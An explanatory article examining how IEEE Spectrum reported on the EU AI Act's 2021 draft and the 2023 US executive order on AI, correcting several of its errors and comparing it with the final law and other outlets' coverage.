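# IEEE Spectrum's reporting on the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI

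## The magazine, its readers and the two kinds of rule

IEEE Spectrum is the monthly magazine and daily news site of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which describes itself as the world's largest professional organization for engineering and the applied sciences. Between 2021 and 2024 the magazine explained to its technical readers two early attempts to regulate artificial intelligence. One was the European Union's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law that sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The other was Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

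The AI Act is legislation, while the executive order was a president's instructions to federal agencies. That difference strongly affects who has to comply with a rule and how long it is likely to last.

### IEEE and the readers of Spectrum

Two American societies, one of electrical engineers and one of radio engineers, merged in 1963 to form IEEE, which launched Spectrum in January 1964. According to IEEE, professional journalists and subject experts explain new technology in the magazine, while original research papers appear in the peer-reviewed journals of IEEE's technical societies. Spectrum covers twelve fields, including AI. An editorial board oversees the magazine's direction and advises its professional staff. IEEE says the board's members are typically senior engineers, scientists or technology executives.

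IEEE membership includes a subscription, so membership figures give a fair idea of the print readership. IEEE Spectrum's *2023 Media Guide* (2023), a brochure for advertisers, puts membership at nearly 400,000. The *2025 Media Guide* (2025) puts it at nearly 460,000, with 50.8 percent of the circulation in the Americas, 31.7 percent in Asia and the Pacific, and 17.2 percent in Europe, Africa and the Middle East together. The AI Act was therefore foreign law for more than four readers in five, though it could still affect them through their products. *Too Perilous For AI?* (Laursen, 2021), Spectrum's article on the Commission's draft, reported that the rules would apply to any use of AI in the EU, wherever the company behind it was based.

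The 2025 guide also lists places where readers work, including Boeing, Cisco, Qualcomm, Raytheon, Samsung, Siemens and the FBI. Advertising staff chose these names to impress advertisers, so the list is not a random sample, but it includes no leading developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to the guide, 89 percent of IEEE members take part in purchasing or specifying decisions for their organizations. A typical reader was probably more involved in buying AI or building it into a larger product than in training a very large model.

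The guide's figures on how closely people read need some caution. The guide reports that 83 percent of readers go through all or most issues front to back, but that the average visit to the website in the year to July 2023 lasted one minute and 24 seconds. The first figure presumably describes print subscribers and the second anyone who followed a link. Many visitors to a web article on AI rules would have read little beyond the headline and opening paragraphs.

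In an essay entered for the Azbee Awards' *Magazine of the Year* category, covering the issues of late 2025, Spectrum's staff wrote that readers want complex ideas in plain language and "thoughtful discussion of technology's social impacts". Law falls under the second of these. The rule for freelancers was narrower. Margo Anderson, a former news manager, told the Association of Health Care Journalists for its *IEEE Spectrum Freelance Market Guide* (2022) that the rough test for a story was to "find the moving electrons".

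### Who writes the articles

Spectrum publishes news by its own editors and by freelance reporters. According to its freelance guide, a news post runs 600 to 800 words, follows the news closely, usually has one source and pays $500 to $650. A longer news story runs 800 to 1,200 words and pays by the word. Features typically run to 2,500 words.

Laursen, a freelance journalist, wrote the May 2021 article for Tech Talk, a Spectrum blog open to staff and freelancers. The piece is close to the shorter format, though the guide's rates date from after it appeared. Laursen seems to have interviewed one person, Lisa-Maria Neudert, a researcher on AI governance at the University of Oxford and the Weizenbaum Institut in Berlin. The other opinions come from published material: a think tank's remark to the Wall Street Journal, a statement by the civil society group European Digital Rights, an article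 in VentureBeat and a column in The Register. This is normal for a short news post about a 108-page draft, but it means the selection of criticisms reflects what other outlets had published in the two weeks since the draft came out.

IEEE Spectrum's *What You Need to Know About Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023) appeared on the day Biden signed the order. It quotes Lee Tiedrich, who studies AI policy at Duke University, and Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University. Both welcomed the order, though Aaronson had reservations about its treatment of training data. They commented before any agency had acted on it.

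IEEE describes the opinion columns as a place for engineers and scientists to comment on policy and on the effects of technology, and a guest author can argue a case without reporting the other side. In January 2024 IEEE Spectrum (2024) ran a guest article by David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who had earlier worked on responsible AI at Meta. Writing in the first person, Harris warned against what he calls "unsecured" AI, meaning models that anyone can download and whose safety features anyone can remove. Harris (2023) had made much the same case a month earlier in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, where he held that such systems deserve no exemptions from regulation. The Spectrum article is therefore good evidence of Harris's position and of the editors' willingness to publish it, but little evidence of what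 the editors themselves believed.

The Institute, IEEE's publication for news about its members, also appears on Spectrum's website. Early issues of Spectrum carried a column on IEEE's governance and elections, but Donald Christiansen, who became editor in 1972, thought that one publication should not combine journalism with its owner's affairs. According to IEEE's short history of *The Institute*, the board approved a separate publication after he had argued for one for several years, and it began as a four-page insert in December 1976 and stood alone from August 1977. It reports on IEEE's decisions, standards activities and members' careers, and reserves space for IEEE's leaders to address members directly.

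The two have since been reunited in print and online. Pretz, The Institute's editor in chief, announced in *The Institute's Print Edition Is Now Inside IEEE Spectrum* that its quarterly print issues would run inside the magazine and its articles would move to Spectrum's website, citing visibility, cost and the environment. The two kept separate editorial mandates, but a reader who arrives from a search engine sees a Spectrum address on articles from both. The Institute's label matters in coverage of regulation because an article that carries it may express the views of IEEE or its officers.

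### IEEE's interest in standards

IEEE has a stake in how governments regulate technology because it writes technical standards, the best known of which is the 802.11 family behind Wi-Fi. The online library that IEEE runs for itself and its publishing partners holds over 14,000 technical standards, according to the 2025 media guide. Some of IEEE's standards deal with the ethics of AI and related systems. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, gives engineers a process for identifying and addressing ethical concerns while they design a system.

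Regulation creates work for standards bodies, as the AI Act shows. The Act states many of its technical requirements in general terms. The Commission then asks European standards bodies to write detailed specifications, and it lists the results in the EU's Official Journal as "harmonised standards". Software that screens job applicants, for example, is a high-risk system and therefore subject to the Act's main technical duties. If the software conforms to a harmonised standard, it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance some other way.

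The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service with updates to October 2026, records that in May 2023 the European Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's harmonised standards. IEEE has no such mandate. CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organizations that provide AI systems, came out only in October 2026. An IEEE standard does not by itself give a company the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does. IEEE therefore gains from the Act indirectly, because engineers and employers who face new duties have more reason to buy standards and join the committees that write them. How much that is worth to IEEE is hard to estimate.

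The interest nearly shows at one point in Laursen's article, which ends with advice from Rupert Goodwins, a columnist at The Register (Spectrum spells the name "Goodwin"). He suggested that technology companies stop grumbling and join the groups that would shape how the rules work in practice, including "industry organizations for AI ethics or assessment". IEEE is roughly that kind of organization, and a sentence disclosing this would have helped. But the article also reports a complaint from European Digital Rights that the draft left companies too much room to regulate themselves, which is against the interests of any industry body, and a single closing quotation is weak evidence of bias.

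### How an EU regulation becomes law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can each amend it. Both must adopt the same wording for it to pass. The EU then publishes the regulation in its Official Journal, and it enters into force on a date set in the text.

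The amendments can be large. According to the Parliament's briefing, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and be built into many products) was added only after the Commission had made its proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. Haber (2024), in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, wrote that ChatGPT had almost derailed the law.

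Under the EU's founding treaty, a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so it binds people and companies without further national legislation. The EU's other main legislative instrument, the directive, sets a result, and each country writes its own law to achieve it, a step called transposition.

Laursen confused regulations with directives when he wrote that member states "often take years to transpose EU-level regulations into their national legal codes". He also named the Parliament as the remaining hurdle and left out the Council. He was right that nothing would change overnight, but the delay came from three years of negotiation and then from the Act's own schedule, under which the first prohibitions applied in February 2025 and most other rules in August 2026. Governments did have work to do, such as setting up the authorities that enforce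 the Act. But they didn't have to write national versions of it, so companies had no reason to wait for a French or Polish one before preparing.

American readers had a further obstacle because the Act relies on a regulatory framework and institutions that many Americans do not know, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, written for US lawyers. They find Europe's product safety regime at the Act's core. Spectrum's readers may have had an advantage over the lawyers, since engineers who sell electrical equipment in Europe already deal with that regime.

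### What an executive order can do

Only Congress can make a federal statute in the United States. A president can issue an executive order, which directs federal departments and agencies under authority that comes from the Constitution or from powers Congress has already granted. Through an order, the president can tell an agency to write guidance, change what the government buys, or begin making a rule under an existing statute. Orders mostly affect private companies indirectly, through what the agencies then do, unless an older statute already lets the government make demands on companies. The 2023 order's reporting requirements relied on one such statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950.

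Drawing on Tiedrich, Spectrum correctly reported in its explainer that the executive branch cannot enact legislation, which is Congress's job, or directly set rules, which is the agencies' job. Tiedrich called the package "creative" for what it achieved within those limits.

Commentators elsewhere gave more weight to the order's limits. An expert interviewed by Northeastern Global News said that agencies are supposed to heed the White House, but that the order lacked the means to enforce action because it came without performance measures or guidance on budgets. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the policy a "big lead-in to regulation", because the working groups it created would gather the information that regulators need. Tiedrich and the Northeastern interviewee disagree less than they seem to, because Tiedrich was judging the order against what a president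 can do alone, and the interviewee against what it would take to change agencies' behaviour.

Rudin's view assumed there would be time for something to follow, and there was little. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. Glover reports in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI* that Trump replaced it with an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Revocation does not automatically undo what agencies have finished, but unfinished work loses its mandate. A rule an agency has made under its own statute stands until the agency repeals it.

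The AI Act has proved easier to delay than to repeal. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the harmonised standards were late. To do that, the Parliament and the Council had to adopt a regulation amending it.

### The rules and the articles side by side

The AI Act's last steps were quick compared with the negotiations. The Council approved the final version on 21 May 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*. Electronic Specifier's *How will the European Union AI Act impact you?* gives 1 August 2024 as the day the Act entered into force. The table shows the main steps alongside four Spectrum articles.

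| Date | The rules | In Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| 4 May 2021 | | Laursen explains the draft |
| April 2023 | | A report on the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes on its version of the AI Act | |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | The explainer on the order |
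| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reach a deal on the AI Act | |
| January 2024 | | Harris's opinion article on open-source AI |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the final AI Act | |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it | |
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes it | |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | |

All four articles predate the AI Act's publication, and only the explainer on the US order covered a rule already in effect. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories for a voluntary six-month halt and was not a legal text. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organized it. Laursen's article, the earliest of the four, describes a draft that Parliament and the Council later rewrote in important respects. The article doesn't mention duties for the makers of large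 language models because the Commission had not yet proposed any.

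## How Spectrum explained the EU AI Act

Laursen's short article correctly described the basic design of the Commission's 2021 draft. Under the draft, the EU would regulate AI according to what people use it for, ban a few uses, put heavy duties on some others and leave most alone. He was less reliable on how the rules would work in practice, and some of his mistakes could have misled an engineer planning a product.

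### The four tiers

Laursen wrote that the draft sorted AI into four risk tiers. Uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, would be illegal. Most of the duties would apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruiting, credit checks and the courts. Limited-risk activities, such as using chatbots or deepfakes on a website, would need a warning label. He mentioned no duties for the minimal-risk tier, for which the draft only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

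The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft, lists three classes of risk: unacceptable, high, and "low or minimal." Splitting the last class is a reasonable simplification, because the draft put disclosure duties on some systems outside the high-risk class. But a system could have both kinds of duties. For example, the maker of a chatbot that interviewed job applicants would have had to disclose that the chatbot was a machine and also meet the high-risk requirements.

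Laursen wrote that the warning label would "allow users to opt in or out", but the draft gave nobody that right. It required makers of chatbots to ensure that people knew they were dealing with AI, unless it was obvious. It also required anyone who made a deepfake to disclose it, with exceptions for law enforcement, free expression and the arts. According to the memorandum, disclosure would let people "step back from a given situation", which may be what Laursen had in mind. But a company that disclosed that it used a chatbot did not have to offer customers a human instead.

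He also wrote that some uses "would be banned outright in public spaces". Only one of the draft's four bans was limited to public spaces. It covered police use of real-time remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, as events happen, by their faces or other bodily traits. The other three applied everywhere and covered harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or people with disabilities, and social scoring by public authorities. The draft's definition of a publicly accessible space excluded online spaces, so a reader who took Laursen literally would have concluded that none of the bans could apply to a manipulative phone app.

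Laursen's shorthand for the biometric ban, "facial recognition", is too broad. The draft did not ban searches of recorded footage or a shop's use of live face recognition. Even the police could use live identification to find specific victims of crime or suspects in serious cases, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They would normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. Laursen was right that these exceptions depended on national law, because each country could decide whether to allow them.

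### Which systems are high-risk, and who checks them

Laursen wrote that a system's purpose and "the potential and probability of harm" would determine whether it was high-risk. A company would classify its product by its intended purpose. The Commission would weigh the severity and probability of harm when considering whether to add new uses to the high-risk list, but a maker of recruiting software could not avoid the classification by arguing that harm was unlikely.

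All three of his examples come from that list. He left out the draft's second route into the high-risk class, which covered AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law already requires an outside body to check that product. Some machinery, medical devices and toys fall into this group. This is probably the article's most serious omission, since many of the engineering magazine's readers work on such equipment. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021), a short notice from later that month, did mention that the Commission had proposed a companion regulation on machinery.

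The draft set out the duties for high-risk systems in seven articles. Laursen mentioned high-quality data, traceability, information for users and human oversight. He did not mention risk management or the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, although these are closest to what engineers already do.

Laursen then wrote that the EU would keep a central registry of high-risk systems and "require approval before deployment". The draft included the registry but did not require approval for most of the listed uses. Makers of recruiting software or systems for the courts would carry out the conformity assessment themselves, a procedure the draft called internal control. The maker would check its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark familiar from electrical goods, register the system and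 start selling. Laursen was at best partly right about credit checks, because the draft made the assessment of banks' own systems part of the banks' regular supervision.

Outside assessment applied mainly to AI in products that already needed it, the group the article left out. It also applied to remote biometric identification, unless the maker had fully applied harmonised standards. The Commission argued that regulation was at an early stage, that the AI sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing was still developing. It reported that more than half of those who commented on enforcement in its consultation, especially business associations, preferred self-assessment combined with checks after sale. The Commission kept the power to require outside assessment for more uses later.

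The mistake makes another part of the article hard to follow. European Digital Rights (EDRi) published *EU’s AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021) on the same day as the draft, and Laursen quoted the group as objecting that the draft "allows too wide a scope for self-regulation by companies". A reader who had just been told that high-risk systems would need approval could not have known what self-regulation EDRi meant.

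Laursen could also have avoided his mistake about transposing the rules into national law, because the draft's final article states that the regulation is directly applicable. The memorandum explains that the Commission chose a regulation so that the same definitions and bans would apply in every member state. The draft also included the delay that companies could plan around, with most duties starting 24 months after the law entered into force.

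### Fines, reach and the comparison with the GDPR

The article correctly gives 6 percent of global annual revenue as the highest fine for companies. That rate applied to banned practices and to breaches of the data requirements for high-risk systems. Most other breaches carried fines of up to 4 percent, and giving the authorities false information carried up to 2 percent. Laursen left out that the highest fine was €30 million whenever that exceeded 6 percent of revenue, as it did for any company with revenue below €500 million. A start-up with annual revenue of €5 million therefore faced a theoretical maximum of six times its revenue, although the draft required national authorities to consider small firms' economic viability.

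Laursen correctly reported that companies outside Europe would have to comply with the law. He did not report that the draft also covered systems operated abroad if their output was used in the EU. The draft exempted military systems. The EU would add similar requirements for cars and aircraft to the separate safety laws for those products.

Laursen compared the proposal with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. He noted that some foreign websites still turned European visitors away, but most had adapted to reach a market of 448 million people. Neudert, the AI governance researcher he interviewed, warned against generalizing from the GDPR but thought it fair to assume that such a large law would have effects beyond the EU. Laursen added that legislators elsewhere would find it easier to follow a template than to repeat Europe's research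 and consultation.

The comparison with the GDPR helps explain the law's reach, since both laws apply to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. It is less helpful for explaining what companies have to do. The GDPR regulates the handling of personal data, while the draft AI law treated a high-risk system much like a machine or a medical device, with technical requirements to meet before sale. A company that had prepared well for the GDPR would still have had to do most of this work.

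### The criticisms Laursen reported

The harshest objection in the article is that the Act could make it "infeasible to build AI in Europe". Laursen took this from the Wall Street Journal and attributed it to a "tech-funded" think tank, but did not name the think tank or give its reasons. As quoted, the claim is too sweeping, because the draft's expensive duties applied only to high-risk systems.

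Neudert said that an experienced legal team would help with compliance, and that it might be hard to write rules that restrained the largest companies but were still friendly to start-ups. The draft contained some measures for small firms, including lower assessment fees and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies could test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Laursen didn't mention these measures, so readers could not judge whether the Commission had addressed Neudert's concern.

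Mona Sloane and Andrea Renda had argued in VentureBeat that the rules were weak on what happens after launch, when AI often develops "in unpredictable ways". Neither was an obvious opponent of regulation. *Now is the time for a transatlantic dialog*, a notice from Sloane's university, NYU Tandon, quotes her calling the Commission the "unbeaten valedictorian of technology regulation".

The draft covered this more fully than the article suggests. It required makers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Authorities could demand access to training data and, where necessary, source code. They could also order a system off the market if it proved dangerous, even if it met every requirement. A narrower version of the criticism still holds, because companies would do most of the monitoring themselves,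 one system at a time, which is a poor way to notice harm that builds up across many systems or comes from AI outside the high-risk class.

Laursen closed with Goodwins's advice that companies join the groups that would shape implementation and enforcement. The advice was practical because the draft left much of the technical detail to standards. Makers of biometric identification systems would be able to assess their own products only if a suitable standard existed.

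### A tool that screens job applicants

An engineer at a company that makes software for ranking job applicants would have learned from Laursen's article that the tool was high-risk and needed good data, traceability, information for users and human oversight. The engineer would also have expected to register it and wait for approval. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the final Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk and summarizes the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The table applies these requirements to the ranking tool.

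| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the tool | In Laursen's article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Work out who might lose out unfairly, such as applicants with career breaks, and test for it repeatedly | No |
| 10 | Suitable data for training and testing | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data favoured one group | Yes |
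| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design, data and test results before the tool goes on sale | Partly, as traceability |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Keep records that let someone trace a faulty ranking | Partly, as traceability |
| 13 | Information for the organization using the system | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it performs badly | Yes |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, overrule or stop the tool | Yes |
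| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Protect rankings against tricks such as hidden text in a CV | No |

The 2021 draft required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any collection of real CVs could be. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible", a change that matters to engineers.

Negotiators kept self-assessment in the Act. Hermanns and colleagues write that it applies particularly when a maker has fully applied the available technical standards. For recruitment tools, Article 43 prescribes self-assessment, which it calls internal control, whether or not the maker has applied the standards. If a standard is late, a company making these tools therefore lacks a convenient way to show compliance, but it does not have to hire an outside assessor.

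After the first assessment, the company has to monitor the tool in use, correct it if it no longer complies and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Rejected applicants may also have a right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The employer is responsible for providing it, but Hermanns and colleagues point out that an employer can hardly explain a ranking if the maker has not built the tool to allow it.

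Some recruiting software can avoid the high-risk duties under an exception that legislators added late in the process. The exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a standard form might qualify. Systems that profile people are excluded, which almost certainly rules out a program that predicts how well each applicant would perform.

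### What a full technical guide contains

The final Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes. Hermanns and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at Saarland University and TU Dresden, wrote their guide for programmers who need to find the parts that affect them. Readers answer yes-or-no questions in a flowchart to find the relevant duties.

The guide examines in detail whether a program counts as AI at all, which Laursen did not discuss. It interprets the Act as covering systems that infer how to produce their outputs, usually by learning from data. Under this interpretation, a Java compiler is not AI, however complex it is. A program that decides asylum cases is AI if it learned from data how to decide them, but not if it follows rules written by people. By the same reasoning, a hand-written filter that rejects job applicants without a required licence would probably fall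 outside the Act, and a ranking model trained on past hires would fall inside. The guide describes this boundary as uncertain and cites legal scholars who want the Act to cover complex rule-based systems as well.

The guide explains that most duties fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. Someone who modifies an existing system so that it becomes high-risk can also become a provider. This matters to the many Spectrum readers who buy AI and build it into something else. For example, an engineer who adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants may take on all of a provider's duties.

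Hermanns and colleagues also explain the exemptions. The Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for scientific research, or to most testing before a product goes on sale, although it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, so the ranking tool's maker could not avoid its duties by publishing the code. If a European employer outsources recruitment to a firm abroad, the AI that firm uses must also comply.

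Despite its length, the guide cannot tell a programmer exactly what to build. It describes many of the requirements as intentionally broad, with standards bodies and courts expected to make them more precise.

### What has changed since 2021

A web search finds no Spectrum report on the December 2023 agreement or the March 2024 vote, but the magazine may well have covered both, since a search can easily miss an article. Meyer's (2024) Fortune article, *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*, reported that the Parliament had passed the law by 523 votes to 46 and that it would take effect in stages until mid-2026.

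The list of bans grew during the negotiations. The final Act also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on social scoring now extends beyond public authorities, so Laursen's unqualified description of it fits the final law better than the draft.

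The highest fine rose to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to *The European Parliament Adopts the AI Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. That fine applies only to banned practices. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry up to €15 million or 3 percent under Article 99 of the Act. The maximum for bad training data, which the draft had put in its top band, fell by half.

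The timetable changed again in 2026, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruiting, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check. Makers of recruiting software will therefore not have to meet the duties until more than six and a half years after Laursen described them.

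## How Spectrum explained the US executive order

Laursen had two weeks with the Commission's draft before his article came out, but Spectrum published its explainer on the US order the day Biden signed it. Few people could have worked through the order's nearly 20,000 words by then, so the explainer depended heavily on outside experts. The description below is based on an extract that George Washington University, where Aaronson teaches, reposted without a byline. The university had an obvious reason to keep the passages quoting Aaronson, and the full article may well cover provisions missing from the extract.

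### The article's account

IEEE Spectrum presented the order as overdue. Its article began by saying that the world had been waiting for the United States to "get its act together" on regulating AI, particularly because so many powerful AI companies are based there. Many experts, it added, considered the order a significant step forward. The extract quotes only Tiedrich and Aaronson, but Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say* supports the claim, reporting that every expert it consulted called the order a meaningful step.

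The United States had been slow to legislate on AI, but Trump had signed executive orders on it in 2019 and 2020. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who tracked earlier orders, told Scientific American that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than half of the required actions. Divyansh Kaushik, a think-tank researcher, told Henshall (2023), in the Time explainer *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that only one department had put the 2019 order into practice. Given this record, the main uncertainty about Biden's order was whether agencies would carry it out.

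The article linked the order to two earlier White House efforts. The first was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five nonbinding principles from October 2022. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, these included protection against algorithmic bias and a right to human oversight. The second was a set of voluntary commitments on managing AI risks, which 15 leading companies made in July and September 2023.

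The Blueprint had much more influence on the order's text than the companies' commitments. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Several of these practices came from the Blueprint, so principles that were voluntary in 2022 would become requirements for agencies. For example, an agency that used AI to flag suspicious benefit claims might have to tell claimants about it, check it for discrimination and offer human review of refusals. Claimants gained no right to sue under the order, because its final section rules that out. The companies' commitments appear only in the section on foreign policy, where Biden asked the State Department to encourage allies to support similar ones.

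### What the order contained

After a list of principles and definitions, the order has eight sections of instructions. They cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's use of AI, and relations with other countries. Most instructions name an official, a task and a deadline. As the blogger Zvi put it in *On the Executive Order*, the order mostly demands reports, almost all of them from within the government.

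Some of the tasks related to the work of Spectrum's readers. The Secretary of Energy had 180 days to report on how AI could improve the planning and operation of the electric grid. Officials also had to review whether the skills required of the government's civil engineers reflected the growing use of AI in infrastructure.

Tiedrich's explanation that the White House leaves rules to the agencies fits most of the order. But Biden came close to writing a rule himself when he set temporary technical thresholds for deciding which companies had to report to the government. The Commerce Department had to apply those thresholds until it defined its own.

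Biden also did not instruct every agency that makes rules. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, which he only "encouraged" to act. These included the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and the Federal Communications Commission, which he encouraged to examine AI's use in managing the radio spectrum. A bank that wanted to know whether its loan model would face new checks for bias likewise had to watch a regulator that had been encouraged to act but given no deadline.

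### From the White House to a developer's tests

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or behave harmfully. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and standards but does not regulate companies, was responsible for the work. It had to coordinate with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The guidelines were especially for developers of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.

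A developer could then adopt the guidelines, adapt them or ignore them. A company preparing to release a chatbot might use them to plan a test in which specialists try to get the chatbot to help with a cyberattack. The company would fix any problems the specialists found and test again. Following the guidelines brought no legal benefit comparable to the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives in the EU.

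The guidance was not entirely voluntary for developers of the largest models. A separate part of the order required them to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", and what they had done to improve safety. Until the guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws and replicate itself. It is unclear from the wording whether a company that had run no tests had to start.

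NIST published several documents on the day of the deadline. Its guide to managing the risks of generative AI was final, but its guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models was a draft for public comment. NIST issued a second draft of that guidance in January 2025, days before Trump revoked the order. Developers therefore never had a final version to report against while the order was in force.

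### Who had to comply

Tiedrich praised the order's "interesting combination of techniques", and its text supports that description. Biden used the government's powers as a regulator, a customer and a funder of research, with very different effects on companies.

| Part of the order | Who had to act first | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and computing clusters | Commerce Department, within 90 days | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act |
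| Checks on foreign customers who train large models on US cloud services | Commerce Department, by proposing regulations | None until a regulation became final |
| Guidelines for red-teaming | NIST | Voluntary, apart from the link to the compulsory reports |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | White House science office, then agencies that fund life-science research | Funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders |
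| Minimum practices for government AI | OMB, then each agency | Indirect, through government contracts |
| Consumer protection and competition | Independent regulators, if they chose | None unless a regulator acted |

Only the first row lists duties that the order placed on private companies without a further regulation, contract or grant. Short summaries could easily blur this distinction. For instance, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) names cloud providers alongside large AI developers as subject to the order's disclosure mandate, but for cloud providers the order only started the process of making a rule.

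The row on government AI probably mattered to more of Spectrum's readers. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, predicted in Scientific American that federal standards would have a "trickle-down effect", because suppliers that must meet them for the government will often build them into what they sell to everyone. That is plausible for software sold in one version to all customers, but less so for a system that a defence contractor builds for one agency. The order also left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum.

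### Aaronson's criticisms

Aaronson worried that the order did not go far enough in governing the data that companies use to train AI. The text supports her, since its many instructions about data that the government holds or buys, such as security reviews of federal data sets that could help someone build weapons, set no rules for the data used to train commercial models. On copyright, the head of the patent office had to recommend possible action to the president, including on the use of copyrighted works in training, but could wait until 180 days after the Copyright Office had published a study. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already required makers of high-risk systems to check their training data.

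Aaronson also called the existing arrangements "a patchwork of principles, rules, and standards" that people did not understand well, and wanted a more defined approach. Biden created a White House AI Council, with a chair and 28 named officials, to coordinate the agencies' work. But the order also added to the patchwork by requiring the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring, and the housing department to write its own on screening tenants. A company selling background checks to both employers and landlords would have had to follow guidance from both departments, and perhaps from a consumer finance regulator. Aaronson spoke of awaiting action by Congress, which could have replaced these separate efforts with one general law.

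### Two other explainers from the same week

Scientific American and Time consulted a larger and different mix of people than appears in Spectrum's extract. All five of Scientific American's experts worked at universities. Time's five were three technology and security policy researchers and an economist, all at different think tanks, and Charles Blanchard, a lawyer and former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army.

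Scientific American's coverage was strongest on whether the government could do what Biden asked. Ho pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, so agencies might lack the expertise to meet their deadlines. He also saw a mismatch between what policymakers expected and what was technically possible. His example was watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in AI-generated content to make it identifiable. The Commerce Department had to report on methods within eight months, but no robust method existed, a problem that could have filled an article in an engineering magazine.

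Other experts named gaps in the order. Rudin found nothing in it that specifically protected the privacy of faces and voices. Jennifer King of Stanford was concerned about military use and surveillance, which the order largely deferred to the national security memorandum. The order required the companies to report continuously, including on training they had only planned, but the magazine described this duty too narrowly, as something to fulfil before releasing a model.

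Henshall focused on what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous, a question Biden had left open. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this "totally unclear". The economist Samuel Hammond expected the government to step in, and thought the Defense Production Act was broad enough to let it block a model's release or even order its deletion. Blanchard considered it already "very aggressive" to use the Act to compel disclosure, and thought any action against an unsafe model would be a stretch that might end in court.

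Toner's reading fits the text best. The order requires reporting but sets no consequence for a bad result. Biden also asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, which suggests that the White House had not yet decided what to do about them. Henshall was less convincing on immigration. He expected changes to the rules for skilled workers to have an immediate effect, but Biden only asked officials to "consider" several of those changes.

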